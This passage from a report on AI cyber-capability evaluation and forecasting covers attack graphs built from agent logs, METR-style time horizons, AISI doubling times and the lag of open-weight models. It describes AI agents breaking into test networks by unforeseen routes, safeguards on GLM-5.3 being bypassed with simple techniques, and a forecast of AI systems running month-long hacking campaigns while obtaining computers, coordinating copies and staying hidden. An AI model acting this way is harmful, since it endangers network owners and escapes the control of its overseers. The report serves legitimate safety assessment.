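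Researchers face a similar choice when they design a test. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, so the models had to find their routes inside the range, and the runs are comparable. This made the test somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker could look things up, download tools or buy a stolen password. An agent with the same freedom might find more routes, but the researchers would then have to decide which of them count.

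### Drawing the graph after the attack

AISI designed Zero Energy and runs its own cloud platform, so it knew both networks about as well as anyone could. AI models still found routes in both that AISI didn't know about, just as human attackers in the 2012 test had taken routes that were missing from MulVAL's graphs. This is good evidence against using a graph drawn in advance as a complete list of what an agent might do.

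A graph drawn after a successful run has the more modest purpose of recording what the agent did. The log shows which steps the agent took and what it gained from each, so researchers can write down each step with its preconditions and effects. They can then add later runs to the same graph, recording shared steps only once. Language models can do part of this work, although the ones that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested left out some details.

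Such a graph could show things about Zero Energy that the success rates don't. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra may have found a shorter route, or it may have followed the same route with fewer mistakes, and a graph of both models' runs would show which. It would also show whether every run passed through the same step. If so, AISI could repair the weakness exploited in that step and test whether the models could still get in.

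The logs also record failures, which could supply some of the success rates that attack graphs lack. A graph of successful routes alone would make every step look easy. If an agent attempted a step in ten runs and completed it in seven, researchers would have a rough success rate for that agent and step, but they would have no rate for steps it never tried.

A merged graph can contain many more paths than the agent has followed. In the network with 20 layers and two ways through each, suppose that one run uses the first way at every layer and another uses the second. The merged graph has 40 steps and 1,048,576 paths, but the agent has followed only two of them. The rest are combinations that ought to work if the steps are recorded correctly. Researchers would have to report followed and untested paths separately to avoid claiming more than a million exploit chains from two successful runs.

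Testers can also compare the next model's results with a merged graph. If a new model solves the range using only steps already in the graph, it has become faster or more reliable at known attacks, and if it adds steps, it has found something earlier models did not. Outsiders can make this comparison only if testers publish the routes in some form, and testers have good reason to be careful when real products are involved. Irregular withheld the technical details of GPT-6 Astra's discoveries because some of the flaws may still be present in systems in use. A graph that numbered the steps but left out the techniques would reveal much less, and would still show how many routes the models used and which steps they shared.

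## Forecasts from trends in test results

A test result describes AI models at one point in time, so a forecast also needs a rate of change. Researchers can estimate that rate by measuring how long a task each new generation of models can complete, and then extend the trend. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed this measure mainly for software engineering, and several groups have since applied it to hacking.

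### How researchers estimate a time horizon

The researchers first find out how long each task in a set takes a human expert. They then run a model on all the tasks and record how often it succeeds. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a falling curve to the results. In METR's method the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. For an invented model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the formula gives these values:

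| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 percent |
| 1 hour | 50 percent |
| 4 hours | 20 percent |

This model has a time horizon of one hour at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, so a horizon means little without its success level. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, so a model might finish a one-hour task in three minutes.

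AISI mostly uses the 80 percent level. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite and the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each. The suite consists of self-contained problems in finding and exploiting weaknesses, for example in websites or in programs whose source code is unavailable. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take.

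Errors in experts' estimates of how long tasks take humans don't always distort the trend. If every estimate were twice the true time, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change if experts misjudged long tasks more than short ones, which seems quite possible, since few people have timed anyone on long tasks.

To get the trend, AISI takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve:

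h(m) = h₀ × 2^(m/T)

The starting horizon is h₀, the number of months since the start is m, and the doubling time is T. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law.

### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) appeared. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

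Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer doubling time since.

AISI checked how much the February estimate depends on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model created the trend. This is not the likely range for future progress, because the check kept the same tasks, human times and starting date. AISI's estimate from three months earlier lies far outside the range, and so did the next two important models.

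The 2.5-million-token limit keeps AISI's estimates comparable over time but adds another uncertainty. AISI has found that raising the limit lengthens the estimated horizons, so estimates made with fewer tokens are probably too low. A fixed limit may also understate growth, since newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. A forecast of what attackers could do therefore needs an assumption about how many tokens they would be willing to use.

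### What happens when models complete the longest tasks

The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time under the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

The method works only if the models fail some of the tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything up to 12 hours, its 80 percent horizon is beyond the longest task, and the results can't show whether it is 15 hours or 150. AISI's estimates for the two models therefore have very large upper margins of error. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all, so the limit also makes them fail often enough for AISI to measure them.

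Six tasks are also a small sample. The models might do worse on another six of the same length, which would make the horizons shorter. AISI has few human timings for these tasks, so their lengths are uncertain too.

Harder tests don't immediately solve the problem. AISI has not used its cyber ranges to estimate time horizons, because it had only two of them when it published its estimates. It has since built harder ones, including Zero Energy, and describes the results there as a sign of rapid advance since April 2026. But a few pass-or-fail ranges aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. The measured trend therefore became unreliable just as models began to improve faster than it predicted.

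### Other estimates of the pace

Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. In June 2025 Sean Peters, an independent researcher, combined five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of roughly five months. The best models at the time had a time horizon of only six minutes at 50 percent success. One weakness Peters lists in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) is that each model had only one attempt at a task.

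Peters's grants led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which carried out a larger study with ten professional security practitioners, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives two doubling times from the 291-task study, 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026, a 360-fold increase, or about eight and a half doublings in seven years.

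AISI also compared its result with METR's data on software engineering, which requires broader but related skills. AISI calculates that the horizons in METR's data have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50 and 80 percent | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
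| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80 percent | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 50 percent | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 50 percent | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 50 percent | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software | 80 percent | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Most of the recent estimates fall between four and six months, which is decent evidence that the pace doesn't just reflect one group's choice of tasks. But the groups tested many of the same models, so if those models were unusually good for their time, all the estimates would be too fast.

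The two Lyptus figures come from the same study and differ only in the starting year. Fitting an exponential curve assumes a constant doubling time, which these data don't have. In 2026, a single curve fitted to the whole record would have forecast growth at about half the recent yearly rate.

The token budget matters about as much as a new generation of models. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, almost two doublings, when its budget was raised from two million to ten million tokens. The Lyptus researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

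### How far open-weight models trail

Another kind of forecast uses the delay between closed and open-weight models instead of extending a curve. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. If the delay is fairly steady, open-weight models should be able to do what today's closed models can do once that much time has passed. The delay matters to defenders because a developer can monitor a closed model and ban users, but can do neither once people have their own copies of a model.

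AISI measures the delay by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The low and high ends of the newer range come mostly from different tests of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks and Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the cyber ranges.

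The seven-month end is probably the better guide to exploit chains, even though it rests on fewer tests, because an agent on a cyber range has to connect its steps. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which supports the shorter gap.

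Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend heavily on the test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Describing Kimi K3 as three months behind because of one successful attempt would therefore be misleading.

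By September, GLM-5.3 had followed. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it matches the scores that the best closed models had on Epoch AI's cyber index 6 to 7 months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's measurement, because the two groups measure it differently. Anthropic's researchers compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before, because both can build complete exploits without human help. They don't claim that the two are equally good. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

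Open-weight models can fall further behind closed models in ability even as the delay between them shrinks. Suppose that closed models double their time horizon every eight months and open-weight models trail by eight months. The open-weight models then have half the horizon of the closed ones. If the doubling time falls to four months and the delay to six, the open-weight models have only about a third of the closed models' horizon (2^(−6/4) = 0.35).

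The preview also fails if open-weight developers can't repeat a particular advance. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether these developers would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 suggest that they have since matched at least part of those jumps.

### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses the horizon that a dangerous ability would require and calculates how long the trend takes to reach it:

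months needed = T × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

A forecast published in March 2026 used this method to estimate when AI systems could run entire hacking campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To meet the minimum standard, a system had to match the work of ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million on an operation. As a rough equivalent, the forecast used a time horizon of one working month, about 192 hours, at 50 percent success.

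Such a system would have to break into networks and also keep itself running, for example by obtaining computers and coordinating its copies. The forecast used a different trend for each set of skills:

| | Running the operation | Breaking into networks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | METR's software tasks | AISI's cyber tasks |
| Starting horizon | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 1 hour 20 minutes (about mid-2025) |
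| Doubling time | About 7 months | About 8 months |
| Doublings needed | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Date | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The forecasters gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess and called their extrapolation naive. The two dates are single estimates for two different sets of skills, not a margin of error. A system that needs both sets would arrive at the later date, and the forecasters note that the slowest ability to develop would hold back the rest.

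The target is also uncertain. If such a campaign required a horizon of six months instead of one, the dates would fall between spring 2030 and early 2032. A 50 percent success rate may be too low for steps that an attacker can attempt only once, such as taking data out without setting off an alarm. At 80 percent, the software horizon drops from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes. But an attacker who can easily retry a step may need a success rate much lower than 50 percent.

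The starting point matters just as much. Peters's six-minute horizon and AISI's figure of 80 minutes both describe the best models of 2025 at 50 percent success, but on different tasks and under different conditions. Starting from six minutes instead of 80 would add almost four doublings, so groups that agree on the doubling time can still disagree by years about the date.

The estimate for network break-ins now looks too late because it used AISI's 8-month doubling time. AISI had already estimated 4.7 months in February but didn't publish that figure until May. Seven doublings take 56 months at the slower rate and 33 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outpaced even the faster rate. The trend data don't show how well the tasks represent a campaign against an alert defender. AISI's tasks are self-contained, and none of the data measure whether a model can stay hidden for months.

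### Trends compared with attack graphs

Forecasting from a trend doesn't require a map of a network. Researchers can update the trend within days of a model's release, and it applies, at least roughly, to many targets. But because the trend is so general, a time horizon doesn't identify any particular attack. A ten-hour task could be one very difficult exploit or fifty easy steps, and an agent that can do the first might fail partway through the second.

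The March forecast partly fills this gap by listing how long real attackers take. They typically need about 48 minutes to move from the first machine they control to another, 11 hours to attempt to take over the system that manages a Windows network's accounts, three days to steal data, and four days to set off ransomware, which locks a victim's files. These figures don't show that a model with an 11-hour time horizon can reach the account system, because they include hours when the attackers were asleep or waiting, while a time horizon measures only an expert's working time on a task. They are also averages over many networks. In a particular network, a saved password might make the account system reachable in minutes, or there might be no way to reach it.

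An attack graph shows the paths to a target but not how fast models are improving. In the three-machine network, all three paths to full control of the database server end with the same step. Suppose a human expert needs eight hours for that step and half an hour for each of the others. A model with an 80 percent horizon of two hours would usually get an ordinary account on the database server and then fail at the last step. Once the horizon reaches eight hours, all three paths become feasible at the same time. The trend gives a rough date for this, but only the graph shows that the paths depend on the same step.

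Combining the two for a real network would be much harder than in this example. Someone would have to time experts on every step, and the steps would have to resemble the tasks behind the trend. The agent would also have to find each step for itself.

A forecast based on a trend in test results goes wrong when the pace of improvement changes, as it did in April 2026, but the error shows up quickly when the next model is tested. An error in an attack graph can stay hidden for longer. If the graph's data lack a flaw or a connection, the gap may go unnoticed until somebody attacks the network by the missing route.

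No published forecast of AI agents' hacking abilities appears to use an attack graph. Abraham and Nair's model does use one to forecast a network's security, but it keeps the attacker's skill constant while exploits and patches change over time.

To forecast agents' performance from an attack graph, researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same network and record a success rate for each step. AISI's results on The Last Ones come closest to this, but they cover a single planned route.
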